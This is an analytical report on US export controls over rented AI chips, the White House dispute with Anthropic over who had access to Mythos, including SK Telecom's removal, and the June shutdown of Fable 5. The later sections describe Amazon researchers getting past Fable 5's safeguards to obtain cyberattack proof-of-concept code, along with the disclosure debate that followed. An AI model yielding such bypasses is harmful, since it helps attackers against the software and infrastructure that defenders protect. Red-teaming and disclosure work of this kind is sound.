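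Industry also doubted that the checks would work. Some of the 2021 commenters thought capable hackers would get around them. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued in its comments on the draft that BIS had offered no substantial evidence that the rule would be effective. It also complained that the definition of IaaS was vague enough to cover almost any online service that lets users enter information. BIS had partly conceded the point about evidence, writing that it lacked the data to put a value on the rule's benefits. The best argument for the rule was probably that it would help investigators rather than stop attacks. They would have had a name, a payment record and a set of IP addresses to start from, even if some of these were false.

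### What the rules in force require

Under export law, BIS learns about customers mainly from licence applications. A company that needs a licence must describe the deal before going ahead, while one that doesn't need a licence usually reports nothing.

| Rule | Who informs BIS | What BIS receives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 statement on AI training | A chip supplier, data centre operator or American service provider that knows of a prohibited use | Licence application | Before the transaction |
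| January 2026 rule on chips for China | The exporter | The buyer's customer checks and a list of intended remote users | With the licence application or, at the latest, before export |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | A supplier or data centre operator providing large amounts of computing power to restricted companies | Licence application | Before supply; by February 17, 2027 for existing services |
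| November 2026 rule, chips sent to five named countries | Recipients with US headquarters | Report in place of a licence | Monthly |

The first of these, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), covers AI training for companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries in the "D:5" group, which are under US arms embargoes. Under the policy, a licence may be needed to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider that will train models for such a company, or to use chips already in a data centre for that training. Americans may also need a licence to provide any support for the training.

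In each case, the licence requirement depends on knowledge that somebody will use the model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A Malaysian data centre that trains a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not need a licence on these grounds unless it knew that a Chinese military intelligence unit would use the model.

Few customers would announce such a purpose, so a lot depends on what counts as knowledge. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* points out that the term includes "an awareness of a high probability". BIS also warned companies not to "self-blind" and issued a list of warning signs the same day. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the signs include a buyer that is evasive about its parent company and one with no apparent need for so much computing power.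 A provider that sees these signs should investigate, but the statement doesn't require it to report them, so BIS may never hear about a customer the provider turns away.

The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), produces more information. It lets exporters seek case-by-case approval to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, where BIS previously presumed it would refuse. The exporter must obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and send it to BIS. If the buyer will rent out the chips, the exporter must also list the intended remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

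This is the closest current US rules come to a customer list for rented computing. But the information comes from the Chinese data centre, which gives it to an American exporter that wants to complete the sale. The list also names only intended users, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it after the chips arrive. The exporter must verify that the data centre won't transfer weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, so BIS should learn of some later changes. BIS says it will routinely confirm that exporters' certifications are accurate, using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

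A rule from January 2025 on companies that manufacture and package advanced chips also includes a KYC form. It was still in effect in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), but it has little bearing on who rents the chips afterwards.

### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could no longer buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, after the United States tightened its controls on China, operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand built data centres to serve Chinese customers, and the four countries rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. Some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China, but operators had no need to smuggle them if they could rent them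 out, apparently legally.

The operators had grounds for thinking they could legally let Chinese companies use their chips remotely. In October 2023, BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether the ban covered chips that stayed in Malaysia while a Chinese company used them over a network. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. An operator could therefore know that its customer was Chinese and still see nothing to report.

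The government knew about the practice in general. The May 2025 statement addressed foreign cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies, and the rise in Southeast Asian chip imports was public knowledge. But BIS had no routine way to learn which company was renting which chips. It now maintains that the October 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along. National Law Review harshly criticizes this position, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice. If BIS is right, some operators were breaking the law for three years while dealing openly with their customers.

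Individual cases have come to light in other ways. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported that Nvidia B300 chips, among the company's most advanced, had been found in a data centre used by China Telecom. The discovery shows where the chips went, but not whether the operator had told its supplier who the customer would be. The article also reported that in November 2026 Nvidia instructed data centre operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia evidently knew by then that some of its customers depended heavily on Chinese demand.

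The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says the US government has reportedly wanted to put another Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, on the Entity List, BIS's register of companies that need special permission to receive American goods. This shows official suspicion but doesn't establish that Megaspeed rented restricted chips to anyone.

### The November 2026 rule

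BIS released an interim rule on remote access on November 16. It took effect on November 19, and the public can comment until January 18, 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or the other restricted countries. This threshold is roughly the full power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several linked sites.

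The rule makes suppliers ask about their customers' customers. If a data centre refuses to provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). When a shipment doesn't need a licence, the supplier must still warn the recipient that using the chips for restricted companies above the threshold would require one. Whoever puts the chips to that use must then apply for the licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This matters because a data centre's customers can change long after the chips arrive, as Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) also notes.

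Most of this information passes between companies. A data centre that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese firm should tell its supplier about the customer, but reaching the threshold does not by itself require the data centre or the supplier to tell BIS. Companies report to BIS without applying for a licence in two situations. Chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand generally need a licence, but recipients with US headquarters can file monthly reports instead. Companies that rely on an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, must tell BIS that they are using it, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

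The January and November rules also apply only when chips are exported or when someone changes how they use chips already abroad. A Chinese company renting the same chips in Virginia appears to fall outside both. The May 2025 statement still restricts what an American provider may knowingly do for that company, but the provider has no routine duty to name the customer. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify the customer and, if the customer trained a large enough model, to report that.

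### Customers who use a finished model

All of these rules were designed for customers who rent computing power. Most of the rules don't apply to someone who sends prompts to Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock, because that person isn't renting a server or training a model.

The 2024 proposal would have helped only indirectly. Its definition of IaaS required that the customer be able to run software it chose, which a person sending prompts to somebody else's model cannot do. The i2Coalition's broader reading might have covered finished models, but BIS had taken the definition from Order 13984 and gave no sign of wanting to cover them. But many foreign businesses that use Bedrock also rent servers from AWS. AWS would have had to identify those businesses because they rent servers, and could then have named them if investigators asked about their use of Claude. It would not have had to report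 their use of Claude, because the reporting duty covered only training.

The rules now in force affect finished models in two limited ways. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese data centre that rents out its imported chips must not give military users or other barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on those chips. This does not cover American models such as Claude. The November rule counts computing power that a customer uses to train or supply models for restricted companies, so a large overseas data centre could fall under the licence requirement if a firm rents it to run a chatbot for Chinese businesses.

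That threshold measures computing power, which is a poor guide to the danger from a finished model. An intelligence service looking for flaws in a power company's software might need one account and a tiny fraction of 750 chips. The Toronto firm in the earlier example could have a Chinese parent and use Fable every day without approaching the limit. Under these rules, neither AWS nor Anthropic, which doesn't rent the firm any computing power, would have to tell BIS that the firm was a customer.

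## The lists of organisations given early access to Mythos

The rules on rented computing did not affect who could use Mythos. In the spring of 2026, US officials learned who had access mainly from lists Anthropic gave them. White House officials say they had approved a list of 111 organisations before they learned of about 50 others with access, including SK Telecom, the carrier they suspected of ties to China.

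Most of this account depends on anonymous sources. Two White House officials gave their version in The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* on June 15, and a person close to Anthropic disputed parts of it in the same article. Wired's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*, which named SK Telecom two days later, also quoted people on both sides.

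### The April dispute over expansion

In late April, about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70. Administration officials told the company they opposed the plan, and one of them confirmed this to reporters on the night of April 29 (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026, *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*). Anthropic declined to comment.

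The officials cited security, but the published reports don't explain what worried them. They may have distrusted particular organisations on the list or thought that every additional user made a leak more likely. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had shown them the 70 names or only told them the number.

Some officials also worried about having enough computing power for the government's own use. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, had speculated that a shortage of computing power was one reason for the limited release. Anthropic had recently made deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more capacity, though it would take time to arrive. But Hindustan Times noted that AI companies can give priority to chosen users, such as the government. Anthropic could therefore have protected the government's access without turning the other organisations away, though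 their service would have been slower.

None of the reports mentions a legal power to block the expansion. But Anthropic seems to have held back, since it didn't announce a new group of partners until June 2.

### The list of 111 and the later additions

Several weeks before the Post's article, so probably in May, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations that were due to get Mythos. Officials reviewed and approved the list. No published account explains why they accepted 111 organisations so soon after opposing a plan that would have brought the total to about 120. Anthropic may have replaced some names, or officials may mainly have wanted to see the names first.

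Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50 more organisations already had access. According to the officials, the company failed to identify them for days, and senior officials began to consider using export controls to take the technology back. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted to impose the controls, while others in the administration thought the step too drastic. When officials received the names, they found a South Korean telecommunications company among them, and one official told the Post that Anthropic had "expanded it too far and wide."

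Officials could object to the 111 organisations before they had used the model, but for the other 50 they could only ask Anthropic to withdraw access it had already given. Withdrawing access doesn't erase what an organisation has already learned from the model, including any flaws it has found in widely used software.

When Anthropic announced the roughly 150 new Glasswing partners on June 2, it wrote that the expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. That suggests the government knew about the expansion in general, but it doesn't show that officials had approved every organisation. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a list of 111, and the Post's article doesn't mention the 150, so readers have to infer how the two numbers relate.

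### How the totals fit together

News reports give different totals for the organisations with access to Mythos, partly because some include organisations that Anthropic had only proposed or selected. In late June, Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) cited a source who put Project Glasswing at about 100 well-known companies and institutions.

| Number | What it counts | Status | Source |
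|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | Initial partners in April | Actual users | Anthropic |
| About 120 | The initial partners plus the 70 proposed in late April | Planned; the White House opposed the additions | Hindustan Times |
| 111 | The list Anthropic gave officials, probably in May | Approved | The Washington Post |
| About 50 more | Organisations Anthropic added beyond the 111 | Actual users, according to officials | The Washington Post |
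| About 150 | New organisations announced on June 2 | Selected; each had to meet security requirements before getting access | Anthropic |
| About 200 | The initial partners plus the 150 | Actual and prospective users together | Bloomberg Government |
| About 100 | Project Glasswing in late June | Unclear | Reuters |

The 120 and 200 are simple sums. The figure of 111 is harder to interpret because the Post doesn't say whether that list included the 50 or so initial partners.

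If it did, the group of 111 was a slightly smaller version of the April plan, with about 60 new names. The later additions would bring the number of users to about 161, some 40 short of the announced 200. Anthropic could have selected the other 40 organisations but not yet admitted them.

If all 111 were new, there would be about 161 new organisations and about 211 in total. Both numbers are close to those announced on June 2, so this reading fits them better. But it would mean that officials approved 111 new organisations within weeks of objecting to 70. The available sources don't show which reading is right.

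It is also unclear which model the list covered. The Post calls it only Mythos, Anthropic's "newest model". Dong-Ilbo's *美, 앤스로픽 AI 외국인 차단뒤엔…中연계 의심 韓통신사* (2026) says the 111 organisations were due to get priority access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9. Organisations that joined Glasswing at the start of June would have received the earlier Mythos Preview. The Korea Times (2026), for instance, expected the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), the state body that responds to cyber incidents, to get the preview. If Anthropic drew up the list of 111 for Mythos 5, it may have overlapped only partly with Glasswing's membership.

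The 50 additions were probably separate from the 50 initial partners, because SK Telecom was still trying to join in early June. The Herald Business reported the company's bid on June 2 and put Glasswing's membership at 52, including the UK's AI Security Institute. If that figure was current, the officials' additional 50 could not already have had access, but the newspaper may have been repeating the public figure from April.

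The Reuters figure of 100 is too low for either reading of the list. The source may have counted only the better-known members, or only American ones, but the article doesn't say so.

### SK Telecom's admission and removal

SK Telecom was an early investor in Anthropic. It paid $100 million in August 2023 for about 2% of the company, a stake that has since shrunk to about 0.3% as Anthropic issued new shares, according to Digital Today's *SKT adds investment in Anthropic joins Series H funding*. The two companies also agreed in 2023 to develop an AI model for the telecommunications industry.

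SK Telecom had given up an earlier attempt to join Glasswing. It tried again after South Korean public bodies joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, apparently taking this as a sign that access requirements had been relaxed. "Discussions are ongoing and nothing has been decided yet," it told The Herald Business for the June 2 article. On June 3 it announced that it had joined and had early access to Mythos, according to The Herald Business' *South Korean firms and government agency join Anthropic-led security initiative*.

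By then, the Financial Times had already listed SK Telecom among the new members, along with Samsung Electronics and the chipmaker SK Hynix, according to Stockopedia's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. SK Telecom said it was conducting tests under strict rules, in a June 4 statement quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Government and Corporations Secure Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. It had probably started using the model, though SK Telecom didn't say in the statement what it was testing.

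Shortly after the June 2 announcement, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access. A person close to Anthropic told Wired that the company complied immediately and that the government didn't threaten export controls at the time. Wired also calls the request an order but doesn't describe any legal instrument.

The officials have not said publicly which ties to China concerned them. SK Telecom's own business there is very small. In 2024 it had about $1.9 million in revenue from China, mostly from investments, and seven staff there, according to Wired, which cites the company's annual report. SK Telecom's sustainability report gives its total revenue in 2025 as 17.1 trillion won. China's share would be less than 0.02%, though the two figures are from different years. The sustainability report also lists a holding company in Beijing, which confirms that SK Telecom has a presence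 in China but not the size of it.

SK Telecom's links with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, were once much closer. They set up a joint venture, UNISK, in 2004. In 2006, SK Telecom bought $1 billion of bonds from China Unicom's Hong Kong-listed unit, which later became a stake of about 6.6%. It sold the stake back to China Unicom in 2009 for about $1.3 billion. According to Wired, SK Telecom still listed an investment in UNISK, worth roughly $17 million, in its 2025 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Washington now treats China Unicom as a security risk. The first Trump administration restricted American investment in it, and in April 2026 the Federal Communications Commission proposed barring US carriers from connecting their networks to it.

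The officials may have been more concerned about the parent company, SK Group, whose other businesses have large interests in China, including in semiconductors and energy. James takes this view in an article that SoylentNews republished at greater length. But if membership of SK Group was the problem, officials would have had the same reason to object to SK Hynix, which also belongs to the group. James reports that SK Hynix received Mythos access in the same expansion, though The Herald Business reported on June 3 that it was still completing Anthropic's security checks. None of these reports mentions a request to remove SK Hynix.

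Korean newspapers looked at network equipment instead. SK Telecom told Dong-A Ilbo that it used no Chinese-made equipment. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각* reported that all three big carriers are understood to use equipment from China's Huawei in their fixed-line networks. The two statements conflict unless SK Telecom meant only its mobile network. Huawei equipment would also point more obviously to a competitor, LG Uplus, which uses it in both its fixed and mobile networks. LG Uplus said it had never applied for Mythos, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

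SK Telecom denied the allegation, telling a Korean newspaper that the anonymous remarks "lack verified facts" and that it had no ties to China. Taken literally, the second claim is too strong, given the Beijing holding company and the UNISK investment. But nothing in the public record shows that a Chinese company controls SK Telecom or that anyone there misused Mythos. Officials may have had intelligence that they didn't share with reporters.

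Anthropic's ownership test would not have identified any of these links, because it is based on who owns the customer. SK Telecom's known links are investments that it and its affiliates made in China. Somebody could object to SK Telecom only after seeing its name and deciding that those investments, or something not yet public, mattered.

Anthropic continued to work with SK Telecom after removing the carrier's access to Mythos, and named it among its local partners when it opened an office in Seoul on June 17. On July 1, after the government had lifted the export controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials to restore access for international members of Glasswing, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

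### Two accounts of who knew

The White House officials say Anthropic took days to identify the additional organisations. The person close to Anthropic told The Washington Post that the company had not withheld the name of a partner with Mythos access and had shared it with "national security partners".

The officials complained about roughly 50 names, but the reply, as the Post paraphrased it, covers only SK Telecom's. Anthropic could have shared that name promptly and still taken days to send the full list. The reply also doesn't specify when Anthropic shared the name.

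Anthropic may also have told one agency, which did not tell the White House. No single office was collecting user lists, and information about Anthropic had failed to reach the White House before. In April, top White House officials had not heard that an Anthropic researcher was about to take over a government office that evaluates AI models, according to Hindustan Times. A company name sent to a technical team at an intelligence agency could just as easily have failed to reach them.

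Some evidence counts against this explanation. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA were the agencies pushing for export controls. If one of them had received SK Telecom's name and shared the White House's suspicions, it would have had a strong reason to pass the name on. No source identifies the "national security partners", and neither side has published a dated message showing who received what.

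The press had also named SK Telecom by June 3, so any official who still had the list of 111 could have checked whether the company was on it. If the White House was still waiting for Anthropic's answer then, the delay hid the other organisations more than it hid SK Telecom.

The two sides also disagree about how much the episode contributed to the June 12 order. The officials describe the additions, the SK Telecom issue and Amazon's later warning about Fable 5 as a series of lapses. A person close to Anthropic told Wired that the company saw the SK Telecom issue and Amazon's findings as separate, and pointed out that the government's letter mentioned neither SK Telecom nor China. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), citing Semafor, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with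 the company.

That last statement is hard to reconcile with a request to remove SK Telecom over alleged ties to China. But the spokesperson may have been responding only to Semafor's report that a Chinese-linked group was suspected of using the jailbreak Amazon found. Anthropic may also not have counted a Korean carrier's access as "Chinese access".

The accounts of when export controls came up are easier to reconcile. Officials say they began considering export controls weeks before June 12, while the person close to Anthropic says the administration first threatened them that day. The officials could have discussed the idea without telling Anthropic.

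### Where the delay occurred

The time between Anthropic's decision to admit SK Telecom and SK Telecom's removal can be divided into six stages. None of the sources gives an exact date for any of them.

| Stage | Best available date | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic decides to grant access | By June 3; SK Telecom was still calling the matter undecided in an article of June 2 | The date of the decision |
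| Access begins | By June 3, when SK Telecom announced it | The date of first use |
| Anthropic tells the government that about 50 more organisations have access | After officials approved the 111; probably late May or early June | The date, and which office Anthropic told |
| Anthropic gives the government the names | "Days" later, according to officials | The date, the number of days, and whether another agency already had SK Telecom's name |
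| The White House objects to SK Telecom | Shortly after June 2 | The date, and who made the request |
| Anthropic removes SK Telecom | Immediately after the request, some days before June 12 | The date |

SK Telecom therefore lost its access less than nine days after announcing it. It may have had access for longer in total, if Anthropic granted it before the announcement.

The dates don't quite match. The officials say they began considering sanctions weeks before June 12, because Anthropic had not identified the new recipients. But SK Telecom, whose name they found when the list arrived, did not confirm its access until June 3. The officials may have used "weeks" loosely to mean about ten days. Or Anthropic may have told them about the 50 in May, when SK Telecom had access or a promise of it but had not said so publicly.

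In either version of events, removal was the fastest stage, because Anthropic could cut off a single organisation as soon as it agreed to. Most of the delay came earlier, while the White House didn't know that the additional users existed or knew only how many there were. Officials who knew only the number had reason to worry, but they couldn't distinguish a hospital or a water company from an organisation they would have rejected.

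### Whether any rule required notice

No published rule required Anthropic to tell the government before it gave SK Telecom access. In late April, the White House was still meeting companies to discuss a possible executive action and best practices for deploying Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It was still drafting guidance when it opposed the 70 additions, so it had no finished policy to cite.

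President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, the day Anthropic announced the expansion. The order set up a voluntary review, and officials had 60 days to decide how to identify the models it would cover. One of the White House officials nevertheless accused Anthropic of failing to comply with the order's voluntary testing regime. The Post noted that the order had not yet fully taken effect. Commerce began to require licences for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 only on June 12, after Anthropic had removed SK Telecom.

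In practice, both companies and officials acted as though the government had a say. Anthropic submitted the list of 111, and officials approved it. The Herald Business wrote that joining a security programme such as Glasswing had reportedly required US government approval. When the newspaper asked an OpenAI official in Korea whether Washington had approved South Korea's entry into OpenAI's programme, the official replied, "Of course." SK Telecom may well have assumed that someone in Washington had approved its membership too.

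The officials' complaint seems to be that Anthropic broke an understanding. Reviewing the 111 had led them to expect to see names before Anthropic granted access. Anthropic may have thought that approval of one list left it free to add similar organisations, especially if it was already talking to other parts of the government about the expansion. None of the published accounts describes an agreement on whether later additions needed approval, which office should receive the names or how quickly Anthropic had to send them.

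By mid-June, the administration was asking for a complete list. One official told the Post that the administration wanted to lift the export controls once convinced that Anthropic had accounted for everyone who had received Mythos and had strengthened the safeguards on Fable 5.

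## Investors and cloud partners as sources of information for government

Officials got the names of Mythos users from Anthropic, but they heard about a weakness in Fable 5 from Amazon. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power and sells its models, and a company in that position can learn a great deal about a developer. No general rule requires such a partner to tell the government what it knows, so officials usually hear only what it chooses to share.

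### What a large partner can learn

Anthropic and OpenAI have relied on a few cloud companies for both money and computing power. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Microsoft and OpenAI announced the terms of their current relationship in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured.

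| Partner and developer | Stake | Money invested | Developer's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.6% | About $18 billion | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.4% | About $33 billion | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | $13.75 billion by January 2025 | $250 billion, announced in October 2025 |

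Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, and both companies probably learn more from hosting and selling its models than from owning part of it. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic told investors that these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) adds that cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of the customer bills outstanding at the end of 2025. To collect those bills, they have to know who the customers are. Anthropic contracts directly with these customers, so it may have their names too.

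Some partners also have contractual rights to information that an ordinary supplier or shareholder would not see. The fullest public account of these rights is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law. The FTC sent compulsory orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI in January 2024 and collected their answers until September. Its staff removed many details from the published report to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company had a particular right.

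More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology such as the models, training methods or source code, in some cases with rights to test or sell it. At least one let the partners place engineers in each other's teams, and a company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, which is close to the distillation that developers try to prevent outsiders from doing.

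Cloud companies also received commercial information. One could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and at least one got advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024 and expected to keep receiving information after giving up the seat. Any company that runs a marketplace for models can also see which models its customers use, including those from developers it has no stake in.

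Little of what a company learns as an investor identifies individual users. Their names are in billing records, which a cloud provider would have even if it owned no shares in the developer. An investor could be more useful to government as a source of early warning, for example about a developer's plan to release a model or give more organisations access to one. But partners hold much of this information in confidence and might need the developer's permission to share it.

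The FTC's study gave government a way to learn what partners know, and the companies had to answer the agency's questions. But the report took a year, and the staff asked about competition, not about who was using the models.

### Amazon's warning and the hours before the order

In the week Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers found a way to get past some of its safeguards and obtain information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon's warning reached the White House two days after the model went on sale. Amazon also promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

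On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he brought up the finding and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day and described the jailbreak, but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

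Amazon gave officials its report that night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then convened top White House officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

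Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", which the caller didn't explain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. On one call, Bessent told him that he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune.

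If the Anthropic source is right about the time of the call, the 90-minute deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still running. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m. The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes came after the letter. But Axios places the ultimatum before the letter, as do Herrera and Nolan, and a deadline running from the letter would have expired about three hours before the shutdown.

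### What remains in dispute

It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy raised the matter himself. Both could be right if officials asked for Amazon's views after he mentioned the finding. Amazon said only that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks", which fits either version. It didn't confirm that it had tested the model at all, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. If officials requested the test, they had found a skilled outside company to check a new model. Otherwise, they learned of the problem that day because Jassy happened to have a call with them.

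The administration's account of Anthropic's response comes mainly from David Sacks. In an X post reported by Semafor, he wrote that officials had told Amodei about the jailbreak and that Amodei called it minor and refused to fix it. Anthropic's side says the company had too little information to act on. Demir (2026) quotes a source who said the company "immediately sought to understand" the threat in order to fix it. Both accounts are consistent with Anthropic leaving the models up after officials first demanded their removal. They differ on whether officials had told the company enough for it to do anything short of a shutdown.

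Officials also gave different accounts of what they wanted. Sacks said Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, possibly for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Repairing Fable 5 would not have met that condition.

The timing of the evidence is just as uncertain. If Amazon told Anthropic about the finding before Jassy's call, as Herrera and Nolan's account implies, Anthropic may have known about the jailbreak on Friday without knowing that it was the threat officials had in mind. The government's letter gave no specifics, and that evening Anthropic could describe only its "understanding" of the concern. By Saturday, Anthropic had Amazon's report and had shared a copy with an outside expert, Katie Moussouris. The published accounts don't give the date Anthropic received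 the report or describe what Amazon included in its first notice. A brief warning would have been much less useful than the prompts themselves.

Moussouris runs Luta Security and helped the Defense Department create its programme of rewards for people who report flaws. After reading the report, she concluded that Amazon's researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that defenders normally ask. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said these concerns centred on getting Fable 5 to write "proofs of concept", which are pieces of code that demonstrate that a flaw is real. Security teams can use this code to test repairs, but attackers can also build on it, which probably explains why informed people disagreed about how dangerous the finding was.

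Anthropic added that other models could produce the same results. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, also said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic. But other sources told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. The Miami Herald attributes a similar description to Moussouris, which is hard to reconcile with her quoted remarks. Her judgement deserves weight because she read the report, but Anthropic chose her as a reviewer.

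Officials may have had other reasons for alarm, including suspected Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which organisation they suspected or how the White House had learned of the possible access.

### How coordinated disclosure differs

Security researchers normally report flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, supplies enough evidence to reproduce the problem and keeps quiet while the maker works on a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker doesn't respond, the finder can publish the flaw or turn to a coordinator, which may be a government agency. The deadline puts pressure on the maker to fix the flaw, and secrecy protects users by keeping attackers from learning about it in the meantime.

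Amazon appears to have notified Anthropic first. But Jassy spoke to the White House within two days after the launch, so Anthropic had very little time to respond before the matter became political.

A long deadline might not have suited this case. Makers of ordinary software need time partly because customers have to install the update. A developer that provides remote access to a model can change the safeguards for everyone at once, so a finder could reasonably expect an answer within days.

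However, a jailbreak may have no complete fix. Anthropic says no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to make them narrow or very hard to find. Moussouris argued that nobody could stop Amazon's technique without making the model worse at finding bugs. If she is right, even 90 days would not have been enough to fix it without that loss, and somebody would still have had to decide how much risk to accept.

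That decision is difficult without an agreed measure of severity. Software companies have long used a common scoring system for ordinary flaws, but Amazon, Anthropic and the White House had no such standard for jailbreaks in June. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a draft framework for rating jailbreaks and deciding how developers should respond, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Axios expected the clearinghouse created by the June 2 executive order to handle such reports, which would give people who find jailbreaks a regular government contact.

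### The case for going to government, and the risks

Amazon had good reasons to tell officials quickly. Fable 5 was already available to the public, and other people could have found the same technique while Amazon and Anthropic discussed it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. Withdrawing its newest product would have been embarrassing, and Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated. Officials can also use a warning in ways a developer can't, such as alerting banks or comparing it with intelligence about foreign hackers.

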